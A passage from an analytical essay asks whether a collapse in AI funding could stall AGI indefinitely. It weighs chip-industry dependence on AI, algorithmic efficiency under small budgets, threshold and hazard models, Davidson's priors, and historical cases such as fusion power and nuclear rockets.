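Data centres brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Fortune. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that they brought in $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion, or about 93%, in the next quarter. Data centres do other work too, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

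The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips and most of the world's other advanced processors. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 57% a year earlier, according to Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*. Smartphones' share fell from 30% to 21%.

The dependence is much greater for some components than for others. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production in 2025, but more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging, which their chips also need. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that can feed data to a processor very quickly. CoWoS packaging sets the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

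Sales of phones and computers therefore still funded most of the production of advanced processors as recently as 2025, but AI's share is rising fast. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI to take about 86% of the capacity of TSMC's 3-nanometre process by 2027. That forecast covers a single generation of chips, while Epoch AI's 12% covers several, so the rise is less steep than a comparison of the two figures suggests.

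Memory makers are heavily exposed to a drop in AI spending. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so they have shifted much of their production to it. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion in future purchases, and multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase in that total. The contracts would protect suppliers for a while if Nvidia could still pay.

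### How a collapse would slow new chips

A chip factory costs about $30 billion to build and loses money if it runs below 75–80% of capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC*. Most of this cost is fixed, however many chips the factory makes. TSMC is currently building 20 factories, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). If AI orders collapsed, it would have half-empty factories and little reason to build more.

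Chips would probably get cheaper at first, because manufacturers would cut prices to keep their factories busy. The harm to later generations of chips would take longer to appear. TSMC has already done much of the work on its next generation, which it plans to mass-produce in 2028, so a crash now would mainly delay the one after that.

TSMC would still have large customers if spending on AI stopped. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, and losing all of its high-performance computing business would leave about $15 billion a quarter, or $60 billion a year. That is slightly more than its total revenue of about $57 billion in 2021, when it was preparing its 3-nanometre process for production. The actual loss would be smaller, because high-performance computing includes processors for personal computers and ordinary servers. However, TSMC now has many more factories to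 maintain than it did in 2021.

Nvidia's business outside data centres brought in $8.2 billion in the latest quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). That is nearly twice what the whole company brought in during the year of AlexNet. At Nvidia's average gross margin, it would leave about $6 billion to cover operating expenses, which were $5.8 billion in the quarter to October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). Gaming chips probably have lower margins than the average, and Nvidia's costs have risen since, so without data-centre sales the company would have to shrink, but it could keep designing chips. Its gaming cards already use neural networks to generate some frames, so gamers would keep paying for hardware that suits AI.

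The end of the internet boom is a useful precedent. Worldwide chip sales fell by about 32% in 2001, yet Intel kept introducing a new generation of its manufacturing process roughly every two years. A new generation costs much more today, and only three companies still compete to make the most advanced processors, so another crash could delay new generations for longer. High-bandwidth memory and its packaging would be affected most, because no one outside AI buys nearly as much of them.

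All of this assumes that people stop paying for AI in general. If investors gave up only on AGI, companies would still need chips to run chatbots, translate documents and recommend videos.

### Do better algorithms need large budgets?

Better algorithms and data have cut the cost of AI even faster than better chips have. A funding crash would threaten this progress if it requires very large experiments.

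In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small Transformer models one at a time and measured how much more computing the models then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test brought the gain to about 76 times, whereas the estimate of threefold progress a year implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

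They attribute most of the difference to scale. Their results imply a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 training budgets. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million adjustable connections.

If they are right, a crash would slow the fall in the effort requirement less than the headline rates suggest, because part of the progress behind those rates was never a steady fall. A series of ever larger Transformers with one further improvement seems to become about 63% more efficient each year when measured against the LSTM, but it stays exactly twice as efficient when measured against an ordinary Transformer. For a system of a given size, most of the saving came all at once, when Google's researchers published the Transformer in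 2017.

The harm to discovery could be more serious. Researchers with little computing power could overlook ideas that help only large systems, and could also pursue ideas that help only small ones. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and said that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. A poorly funded laboratory could spend years on such an idea without finding out that it fails at larger scale.

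Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the dependence on experiments as their starting point. They assume that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the computing that developers spend on experiments. The number β represents how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ represents how much extra experiments help. While E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If the growth of computing halves, so does the growth of efficiency.

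One model forecasts the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI expected its spending on computing to grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown means that systems able to do a month's work with 80% reliability arrive seven years later than they would if the past trend continued.

Whitfill and colleagues modelled a slowdown, but their equation gives a rough idea of what a crash would do. Suppose β and λ are both 1 and efficiency is tripling each year when spending on experiments stops growing. Efficiency then rises by the same amount every year instead of the same percentage. After ten years it is 12 times as high, compared with 59,000 times if it had kept tripling. If spending on experiments falls by nine-tenths and then stays flat, efficiency only about doubles in ten years. Progress slows drastically in both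 cases but does not stop.

However, the equation leaves out researchers' labour and assumes that only computing limits new ideas. The history of those ideas suggests that other things limit them too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, or on a machine with eight H100s, like the one Karpathy rented.

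Even the Transformer took little computation to discover. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10^19 calculations, which one H100 could do in just over a day. Two other innovations on his list came from the University of Edinburgh, where Lighthill's report had helped to ruin the AI laboratory. One was a way of splitting rare words into common fragments, and the other was a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside a network within a stable range.

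Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, not the failed attempts or the later work that showed which ideas were worth using in large models. The computing used to develop the more demanding innovations has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips get cheaper. This may mean that the easy discoveries are running out, or only that researchers use whatever computing they have. Barnett expects that if computing were scarce, researchers would run smaller experiments and look for ideas that need less of it.

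Patel and Han, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, measured how much such small experiments can gain. They trained small models with public methods and text collections chosen to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they raised efficiency about 1.57-fold a year, so the computing needed for a given result fell by about 36% annually.

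That is roughly half the yearly gain in the well-known threefold estimate, and a small laboratory could check it on a modest budget. But the public methods and text collections of those years were partly products of the boom. Most of the collections were also drawn from the same archive of web pages, and Patel and Han point out that nobody can keep improving a fixed stock of text forever.

Small laboratories may also be able to automate part of the search. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes a program that looks for better ways to train language models. It tries each idea on a small part of the training data and runs a full test only on the promising ones. A complete search takes thousands of hours on a single chip. At the $3 an hour that Karpathy paid, this would cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, which an ordinary research grant could cover.

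### What a crash would leave behind

The boom has also produced things that would survive it. Anyone could still read the published methods, and people who have downloaded a model could keep using it after its maker went bankrupt. They could also use it to train smaller models or to select better training text. Karpathy, for example, used a collection of text that Llama 3 had helped to filter.

Trained people would survive too, though many would leave for other work. Some know methods that their employers never published, and a crash might spread those methods as the staff of failed companies looked for new jobs. Their knowledge lasts only as long as they do, so most of it would be lost in a fifty-year winter unless universities kept teaching the subject.

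The chips would not last as long. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and blamed nearly 60% of them on the chips. That is about one fault a year for every ten chips. Restarting the machine fixes many faults, but even if every fault destroyed a chip, about half the chips would still work after seven years.

Chips usually become obsolete before they break. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. At the recent rate of improvement, a new chip offers about seven times as much computing per dollar as one from five years earlier. If a crash slowed the development of new chips, the old ones would be worth keeping longer.

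Idle chips could also become very cheap to use. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs roughly 11 cents an hour at a typical industrial electricity price. The owner of an idle chip could rent it out for little more than that, a small fraction of the $3 an hour that Karpathy paid. At 11 cents an hour, the electricity for his entire GPT-2 run would cost less than $3.

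The fall in graphics card prices in 2022 is a small precedent. People had bought large numbers of cards to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which stopped rewarding that kind of calculation in September of that year. Many owners sold their cards, and second-hand prices fell. The latest AI chips would be harder to reuse, because Nvidia sells many of them in liquid-cooled cabinets that draw over 100 kilowatts each. A university could rent time on a cabinet in a data centre but could not run one in an ordinary office.

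### The fibre left by the telecoms crash

People who expect an AI crash to leave something useful behind often point to the telecoms crash of 2001. According to an estimate in The Economist in 2002, the amount of fibre-optic cable in the ground grew fivefold between 1998 and 2001. Better equipment at the ends of the cables increased each strand's capacity a hundredfold, so total capacity grew 500-fold, while demand grew only fourfold.

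Most of the fibre lay unused, and its owners went bankrupt. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it failed in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million. Cheap capacity then helped make services such as online video affordable, but the investors who had paid for it got little of the benefit.

An AI crash would resemble this in some ways. New owners could buy data centres at a fraction of their cost, and the buildings and power connections would last for decades. Second-hand chips are also easier to move than buried cable.

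The comparison fails for the chips themselves. The fibre-optic cable that carries internet traffic can last 25 years or more and needs little power, and new equipment at its ends can make it carry far more than its builders planned. A chip's hardware never gets faster, although better software can get more out of it. The chip also needs electricity whenever it runs. A stock of used chips would give AI researchers perhaps five to ten years of cheap computing.

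There may also be fewer unused chips than there was unused fibre. Nvidia's chief executive said in November 2025 that cloud companies had sold out of its processors. Computing would become very cheap only if many current customers stopped paying for it.

### Slower, but still falling

The effort requirement would almost certainly keep falling after a crash, but more slowly. For the first few years, at least for a small group, it might fall about as fast as it did during the boom, because chips would be cheap and researchers would still be learning from the boom's methods and models. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that slower growth in computing would take two or three years to slow AI progress.

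After that, how fast costs fell would depend on gamers, phone buyers and universities. Suppose the computing a dollar buys doubled only every five years, and better algorithms and data raised efficiency by 20% a year. Both rates are guesses, well below those of the recent past. The cost of the computing needed for a given system would still fall by about 27% a year, compared with about 78% if chips kept improving at their latest rate and algorithms at the estimated threefold a year.

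Progress in algorithms would be less reliable than progress in chips. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* predicted similar gains only in areas that attracted similar amounts of computing or researchers' time, and a neglected field would have little of either. Years might pass without a new design as important as the Transformer, and costs would then fall only as fast as chips improved.

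Costs would stop falling altogether only if chips stopped improving for everyone, including people with no interest in AI. Physical limits might eventually cause that, but a shortage of money for AI would not be enough.

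## How little money, for how long, would prevent a prototype?

Falling costs can end a funding winter only if a lack of money is holding AGI back. Many AGI researchers doubted that it was, even when their field had little funding. In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, an AGI conference in Washington. The participants shifted their predicted dates for human-level AI by only a few years when they imagined research funding of $100 billion a year.

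### What AGI researchers thought money would do

The survey asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing for a person in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans. For each milestone, participants gave a best guess and a range of dates, with and without the extra money. For the Turing test, the median answers were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Eleven of the participants were at universities, including six doctoral students. Most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations.

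Many respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, which a large budget would not necessarily produce. One expected it to grow out of a long succession of tools that would take time to mature even in a crash programme. Several predicted that massive funding would slow the work because scholars would turn to administration and making money, and another feared corruption and the suppression of dissent. Several recalled well-funded projects that had followed a single approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation, and preferred modest grants to many groups with different ideas. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the survey, likewise reports that doubt was greatest about large sums concentrated on a few approaches.

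Goertzel and colleagues thought these answers were probably sincere, since the respondents would have gained the most from a large increase in funding. But people who stay in a poorly funded field are likely to believe it can succeed on little money, since anyone who thought AGI needed billions had good reason to leave. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, complained that most such surveys had polled enthusiasts, people outside AI, or groups not selected objectively.

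Because of a typing error, some survey participants saw a figure of $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so the small change in dates partly reflects a much smaller sum. But even $1 billion a year was 200 times what Goertzel wanted for his own project in 2010, so the error does not invalidate the result. A bigger limitation is that the survey asked about adding money, while a permanent winter would take it away. A researcher with a salary and a computer might gain little from a hundred more colleagues but could do almost nothing without the salary.

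Later experience suggests that the respondents underestimated what money could do. They were partly right about ideas, since the Transformer took little computing to discover, but much of its advantage appeared only in large systems. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) reports that spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. By 2020 OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 for about $4.6 million. Davidson took $100 million as a conservative guess for the cost of the largest run by 2036, but according to Sam Altman, GPT-4 had already cost more than that by 2023.

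Most of the boom's money also went to one approach, neural networks, although the respondents had warned against such concentration. The boom produced the most general AI systems so far. Nobody knows how far AI would have got with the same ideas and a hundredth of the money, but the builders of those systems clearly did not think a small budget was enough.

### How long a fixed budget would have to wait

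A simple threshold model treats money as the only obstacle. Suppose a prototype would cost R₀ to build today and this cost halves every h years. A project that can spend B must wait until the cost has fallen to B, which takes

h × log₂(R₀/B) years.

The logarithm is the number of times the cost has to halve. The numbers that follow are invented. If a prototype would cost $1 trillion today and a project has $100 million, the cost must fall by a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 halvings. The table shows how long this project and two poorer ones would have to wait.

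| Budget | Cost halves every year | Every 3 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 13 years | 40 years | 133 years |
| $1 million | 20 years | 60 years | 199 years |
| $1,000 | 30 years | 90 years | 299 years |

The budget matters much less than the rate at which costs fall. Halving the budget lengthens the wait only by the time it takes costs to halve, and cutting it a hundredfold lengthens the wait by less than seven times that. The cost of matching existing systems has recently halved in less than a year, but the first AGI would have no predecessor to copy, so its cost might fall much more slowly.

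The model doesn't fit what the AGI-09 respondents said. Suppose the whole field was spending $100 million a year in 2009, which is probably too high. Raising that to $100 billion would have the same effect as halving the cost of AGI about ten times. If it brought AGI only four years closer, the cost must have been halving about every five months. The respondents more likely believed that money was not the main obstacle, in which case a shortage of money would not be the main obstacle either.

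Uncertainty about R₀ matters as much as uncertainty about the budget. In *What would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel put the cost of a toddler-level system at $25 million, which he thought would be enough to attract further funders. That is one 40,000th of the invented figure of $1 trillion. If costs halve every three years, the difference amounts to 46 years of waiting. However, most of Goertzel's budget was for salaries, which don't fall at that rate.

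### What happens if the cost stops falling

The model becomes hard to believe in the bottom row of the table. A project with $1,000 could not pay one programmer for a week, however good its computer was. Some costs probably have a floor, because people need wages and computers need electricity.

Suppose the cost of a prototype starts at $1 trillion and halves every three years until it reaches a floor of $10 billion, after about 20 years. A project that can spend only $100 million on each attempt, and has to start from scratch every time, will never succeed. In this version of the model, a permanent winter is possible even though people keep paying for AGI research and costs have fallen a hundredfold.

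The outcome changes if the project can build on its earlier work. At $100 million a year, it would do $10 billion worth of work in a century. If it saved the money instead and earned 3% a year above inflation, it would have $10 billion after about 47 years. The annual budget would also grow if a sponsor gave AGI a fixed share of a growing economy. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) puts the doubling time of the world economy at roughly 20 years, and at that rate an annual budget of $100 million would reach $10 billion in about 133 years.

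However, work loses value over time. If a fraction d of the accumulated work becomes useless each year, its value levels off at B/d, where B is annual spending. A project that spends $100 million a year and loses 5% of its work each year can never accumulate more than $2 billion worth. To pass the $10 billion floor, it has to lose less than 1% a year, which is hard when software becomes outdated and team members retire.

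Goertzel's project had both advantages and losses of this kind. He had been refining the same design since about 1996, through the collapse of one company and years of working for another. But he wrote on his blog that at least half of a new team should already have experience with his software, because newcomers would spend too long learning it. He also warned that 40% of a brain doesn't provide 40% of a brain's abilities. A project like this can need a great deal of work before it has anything to show an investor.

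### The technological completion conjecture

The technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's paper is a much more general version of Loosemore and Goertzel's argument about allied fields. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. On this view, funding decisions can change the order in which capabilities arrive but can't permanently prevent any of them.

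He compares research to pouring sand into a large, finite box. The sand piles up first where someone pours it, but if the pouring continues, it eventually fills the whole box. Similarly, a neglected capability may arrive by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent AGI winter would be an example of the second.

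The conjecture therefore can't refute the permanent winter, because anyone who believes in the winter already rejects the conjecture. But it helps explain what a permanent exception would need. If general progress keeps reducing the effort required to build AGI towards zero, any remaining interest in AGI will eventually be enough. If that effort never falls to a level that anybody will fund, general progress can continue for ever without AGI being built. Bostrom allows for exceptions, and says that someone could find the conjecture plausible without thinking it strictly true.

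AGI would be an odd exception, though, because many separate technologies could lead to it, including brain emulation and the gradual improvement of narrow programs. If one route needed a minimum amount of funding, that would not block the others. A machine that only one expensive method could produce would be much easier to neglect.

### Why low effort is different from fading effort

The threshold model assumes that success is certain once a project has enough money. Research is less predictable than that, and a hazard model allows for luck. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per year that someone builds a prototype, given that nobody has yet. The chance of reaching year T without one is

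exp(−∫λ dt),

where the integral adds up the hazard rate from now until T. The rates used here are invented too. At a constant 1% a year, the chance that nobody has succeeded is 37% after 100 years and 5% after 300. At a hundredth of that rate, it takes 10,000 years for the chance to fall to 37%. That would be permanent by the standards of any government or company, but the chance still falls towards zero.

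Suppose the rate starts at 1% a year and decays continuously at 10% a year, halving about every seven years. Over all future time it adds up to 0.01/0.10, or 0.1, so the chance that nobody ever builds a prototype is exp(−0.1), about 90%. If the rate decays at 1% a year instead, that chance drops to 37%.

Preventing AGI for ever therefore requires the effort to build it to fade towards zero fast enough, not just to stay low. Bostrom makes this point about civilisations that repeatedly rise and collapse. He argues that one will eventually break out of the cycle unless the chance of doing so "converges to zero at a sufficiently rapid rate".

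He also thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle, since it allows for complete stasis. The same is probably true of funding, because each boom in a cycle would give researchers another chance to build a prototype, whereas steady neglect would gradually remove the teachers, students and projects that could produce one.

Progress in allied fields counteracts this decay. The hazard rate depends on how much effort people make and how likely each hour of work is to succeed. Suppose effort falls by 10% a year, but better tools make each remaining hour 7% more likely to succeed each year. The hazard rate then falls by only 3% a year, and the chance that AGI is never built is about 72% instead of 90%. If better tools raise the chance of success per hour by 10% a year or more, the hazard rate doesn't decline and somebody eventually succeeds.

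This is a more precise form of Loosemore and Goertzel's claim that a permanent winter is unstable. Their claim holds if allied fields improve the odds at least as fast as researchers leave. But they assumed that steady progress elsewhere would be enough. It might not be if the field emptied quickly, and better tools make no difference if nobody is working on AGI.

### Counting years, researchers or computing

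Davidson's semi-informative priors are a more developed version of the hazard model. He uses them to estimate the chance of AGI from very little information: how long people have been trying, how much research and computing they have used, and that they have not yet succeeded. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. This is a stricter standard than a convincing prototype would have to meet.

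Davidson started with Laplace's rule of succession, treating each year since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91%. Davidson considered this absurd for an ambitious research project. He replaced the 50% with 1/300, based on comparisons with other research goals and with technologies that transformed work, though he called all these arguments fairly weak. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is then 1/(300 + n), which is 1/364 after the 64 failed years he counted up to 2020.

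The estimate falls even if nobody reduces their effort, because each failure is evidence that AGI is hard, but it falls too slowly to make it likely that AGI is never built. The formula implies that the chance of a further T years without AGI is 363/(363 + T), which is one-half for 363 years and about 9% for 3,630. This chance approaches zero as T grows, so under the formula, research that continues without limit is certain to succeed eventually.

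A calendar year passes whether or not anyone funds research, so this version can't represent a funding winter. Two of Davidson's other versions can. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers have ever done, and in the other, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing that anyone has used to develop an AI system.

The two give very different results for a flat budget. Suppose the number of AI researchers had stayed constant from the end of 2020 onward. Each further 1% increase in total research would take longer than the last, because the total would keep growing. With Davidson's central settings, the chance of AGI is about 11% over the next century and 20% over the next thousand years. It reaches 50% only after some two billion years, so although AGI is still certain to arrive eventually, that certainty is no help in planning.

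Now suppose that computing is what counts and that the largest project always spends the $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost. Davidson assumed that computing would get a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036. If prices kept falling at that rate, the same budget would buy more computing every year and the trials would continue steadily. The chance of AGI would be about 22% after a century and 50% after 360 years.

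The price of computing can't fall that fast for 360 years, because it would have to drop by a factor of 10⁴⁵. If it dropped by a factor of ten billion and then stopped, the project would run out of new trials and would have about an 18% chance of ever succeeding. A flat budget therefore makes a lasting winter likely on either count, unless prices fall for a very long time or something other than scale also helps. Better algorithms could help, but the computing version leaves them out.

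Davidson deliberately ignored evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, so these percentages are not forecasts for today. His overall estimates of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100 are starting points, to be adjusted for that evidence. The percentages also depend heavily on the 1/300 figure, and he thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 was reasonable.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* went further and called the method useless, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial" and that the chance of success on it is no guide to later ones. Davidson's framework can meet the first objection, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of AGI arriving within 299 trials, which doesn't require anyone to identify the first trial. But someone still has to choose the probability, and the history of other technologies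 constrains it only loosely.

### Everyone has to keep refusing

A permanent winter also requires every possible funder to refuse every year. Suppose, to use another invented number, that there is a 2% chance each year that some government, company or rich individual makes a serious bet on AGI. The chance of at least one such bet is then 64% over 50 years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and 87% over a century. The result would be roughly the same with 200 possible funders who each had a one-in-10,000 chance of making such a bet in a given year.

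The average funder's opinion matters little, because the most optimistic funder can act alone. Funders also have different motives, so an army might pay for a project that a venture capitalist considered hopeless, and a billionaire might pay for one that both had rejected. A reader of Goertzel's blog argued in 2010 that if well-meaning people could not build AGI for lack of money, others would, perhaps because they wanted power.

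The best reason to call the winter unstable is probably that a single investment can end it, even after thousands of refusals. Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind was of this kind.

The calculation assumes that each year brings an independent chance of a serious bet, but funders often copy one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they all believe AGI is impossible and will never change their minds. Otherwise, the chance of a serious bet is 4% a year. The overall chance in the first year is still 2%, but the chance of a bet within 50 years falls from 64% to about 44%, and it can never rise above 50% over any period. It is easier to imagine a permanent winter resulting from one lasting, shared belief than from a long run of separate refusals.

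A serious bet can also fail. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone makes such a bet, and each bet has a 10% chance of producing a prototype, the annual chance of a prototype is only 0.2%. At that rate, the cumulative chance is about 10% after 50 years and reaches 50% after nearly 350. A spectacular failure might also discourage the next funder, as the disappointments of the 1980s did. The unanimity argument shows that a total refusal to fund AGI is hard to sustain, but it doesn't follow that somebody will build it.

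Governments could try to enforce a refusal. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, doubted that any reasonable law could delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous", though he made an exception for an unshakeable regime. Bostrom similarly suggests that a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance could hold technology at a plateau. Either would be a ban rather than a funding winter, because the authorities would be stopping investors who might be eager to pay. Without such a regime, the refusal has to be voluntary in every country, including those that would gain most from breaking it.

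### If AGI is not feasible

The main assumption in both models is that AGI is feasible. In the threshold model a prototype has a finite cost, and in the hazard model researchers have some chance of building one. If AGI is impossible, a lack of money will not be the reason it is never built. Both models also assume that technological civilisation continues.

Davidson's central estimate starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and his most cautious estimate starts with 20%. Failure should raise that chance, but only slowly. When he started with 20% and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raised it to 23%. Someone who had expected quick success, with a first-trial probability of 1/10, would have to raise it from 20% to 67% after the same failures.

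People living through a funding winter would learn even less about whether AGI could work, because they would see few serious attempts. After a century without a prototype, an investor might conclude that AGI was impossible, even though nobody had paid to find out. That mistake could keep investors refusing to fund AGI, and a cheap experiment with a surprising result would be the most likely way to correct it.

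## Have other technologies lost their funding for good?

AI has been through too few winters to show that funding always returns, so this section looks at other technologies. To keep the comparison fair, it includes only those with a documented collapse in funding, either before they reached their main goal or after they reached it and their sponsors gave them up. Fusion power and nuclear rocket engines lost their funding before reaching the goal, while crewed Moon landings and supersonic passenger flight lost theirs afterwards.

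The rule leaves out molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal from the 1980s for machines that would build objects atom by atom, because it never had a large budget to lose. The American government has spent billions of dollars on "nanotechnology" since 2000, but mostly on chemistry, materials and electronics. This omission is a problem because AGI in 2011 was also a neglected idea next to a well-funded field with a similar name. A list of funding collapses will always miss technologies that never attracted funding, and those may be the most likely to stay in a permanent winter.

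### Fusion power

A fusion reactor heats and compresses light atoms such as hydrogen until they join and release energy. The American government has funded fusion research since 1951, and the energy crises of the 1970s made it a priority. The yearly budget for magnetic fusion, the main approach, rose from $112 million in 1973 to $667 million in 1977, in 1992 dollars, according to the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's table *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*.

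The Department of Energy estimated that a demonstration fusion plant could be running by 1995 for $12.1 billion in 1981 dollars. By PPPL's figures, magnetic fusion received only about $4.3 billion, also in 1981 dollars, between 1981 and 1995. Fusion researchers can therefore say, as Goertzel could, that nobody paid for the full plan.

The US fusion budget fell steeply from 1985, and Congress cut it again for 1996. The American Institute of Physics put that cut at 34.5%, from $372.6 million to $244.1 million, while *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000) put it at 40%. By 1999 the budget was 70% below its 1977 peak, after adjusting for inflation. Congress also told the Department of Energy to concentrate on the underlying science and to leave ITER, an international reactor project.

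Rowberg reviewed 42 years of committee reports and found that Congress consistently supported the goal of fusion, but expected success to take decades and worried about the federal budget. The loop that Loosemore and Goertzel described depends on investors' disbelief, but fusion lost most of its budget while Congress still believed in it. The venture capitalists in Prague had raised a similar objection to AGI, saying they would have to wait too long.

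Meanwhile, spending on laser fusion rose from $165 million in 1995 to $447 million in 1999, in 1992 dollars. The department's defence programmes paid for this work as a way to study nuclear weapons without exploding them. In December 2022 the laser they funded, at the National Ignition Facility in California, produced the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than the laser light delivered to the target, though far less than the laser drew from the grid.

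Private investors have since brought the money back. Fusion companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion over six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). By comparison, the 1977 budget for magnetic fusion was about $1.3 billion in today's money. The gap lasted about 36 years, counting from the decline of 1985 to 2021, when the Fusion Industry Association began surveying these companies.

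In Cyprus Mail's *Global fusion energy investments hit record $4.48 billion* (2026), the association's chief executive attributed much of the latest rise in investment to demand for electricity, particularly from AI data centres. Microsoft and Google have already agreed to buy power from planned fusion plants. Most of the fusion companies expect to supply the grid by the 2030s, but they have an obvious interest in sounding confident. Funding has recovered, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant.

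### Nuclear rocket engines

A nuclear thermal rocket uses a reactor to heat hydrogen, which expands and rushes out of a nozzle. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than a rocket that burns fuel. The American programmes to develop one, Rover and NERVA, employed 1,800 people and tested 13 research reactors and six NERVA reactors or engines in the Nevada desert, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023).

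The obvious mission for the engines was sending people to Mars. Politicians worried more about having to pay for that mission if the engines worked than about the engines failing. *Atomic energy: The rosetta stone of space flight* explains that Congress rebelled against a larger version, NERVA II, because it feared being drawn into a Mars expedition that would cost $200 billion. President Nixon cancelled what remained of the programme in January 1973, after 17 years and roughly $10 billion in 2025 dollars, according to Big Think.

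DARPA tried again to develop a nuclear rocket in 2021 with a project called DRACO, and NASA joined in 2023. That July, they planned to fly an engine in late 2025 or early 2026, according to *NASA, DARPA to launch nuclear rocket to orbit by early 2026*. DARPA cancelled the project in 2025. Its deputy director, Rob McHenry, said in Breaking Defense's *DARPA's DRACO nuclear propulsion project roars no more* (2025) that DRACO dated from before SpaceX had sharply reduced the cost of launches. When putting more propellant into orbit is cheap, an engine that saves propellant is worth less. According to The Space Review, DARPA had also reconsidered whether nuclear thermal propulsion was the best approach.

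This case is a problem for Loosemore and Goertzel's reply about allied fields, because progress in a neighbouring field made a rival cheaper and removed the reason to build the neglected technology. The same would happen to AGI if narrow programs became so good and so cheap that nobody wanted a general one. That seems less likely, because the builders of narrow programs keep finding reasons to make them more general.

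A related technology, nuclear electric propulsion, uses a reactor to generate electricity for the thrusters. Machi's *Proposed NASA Budget Zeros Out Nuclear Thermal Propulsion Tech* reports that NASA's budget request for 2026 would have ended work on both kinds of nuclear propulsion. But in March 2026 NASA announced a nuclear electric spacecraft, SR-1 Freedom, to launch towards Mars in late 2028. In November NASA said it had settled the main elements of the design.

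The agency's record gives some reason for doubt. In 1965 it put a small reactor into orbit that ran for 43 days. Since then it has spent more than $20 billion on at least 12 programmes for nuclear-powered spacecraft, according to Marfa Public Radio's *NASA wants to send a nuclear-powered spacecraft to Mars and beyond* (2026). The agency blames the lack of results on "an execution problem". Loosemore and Goertzel thought that one large burst of investment would eventually produce a prototype. Nuclear propulsion has had a dozen smaller bursts, but sponsors abandoned them before anything flew, and about 54 years after NERVA ended, there has still been no flight of a nuclear thermal rocket.

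### Crewed Moon landings

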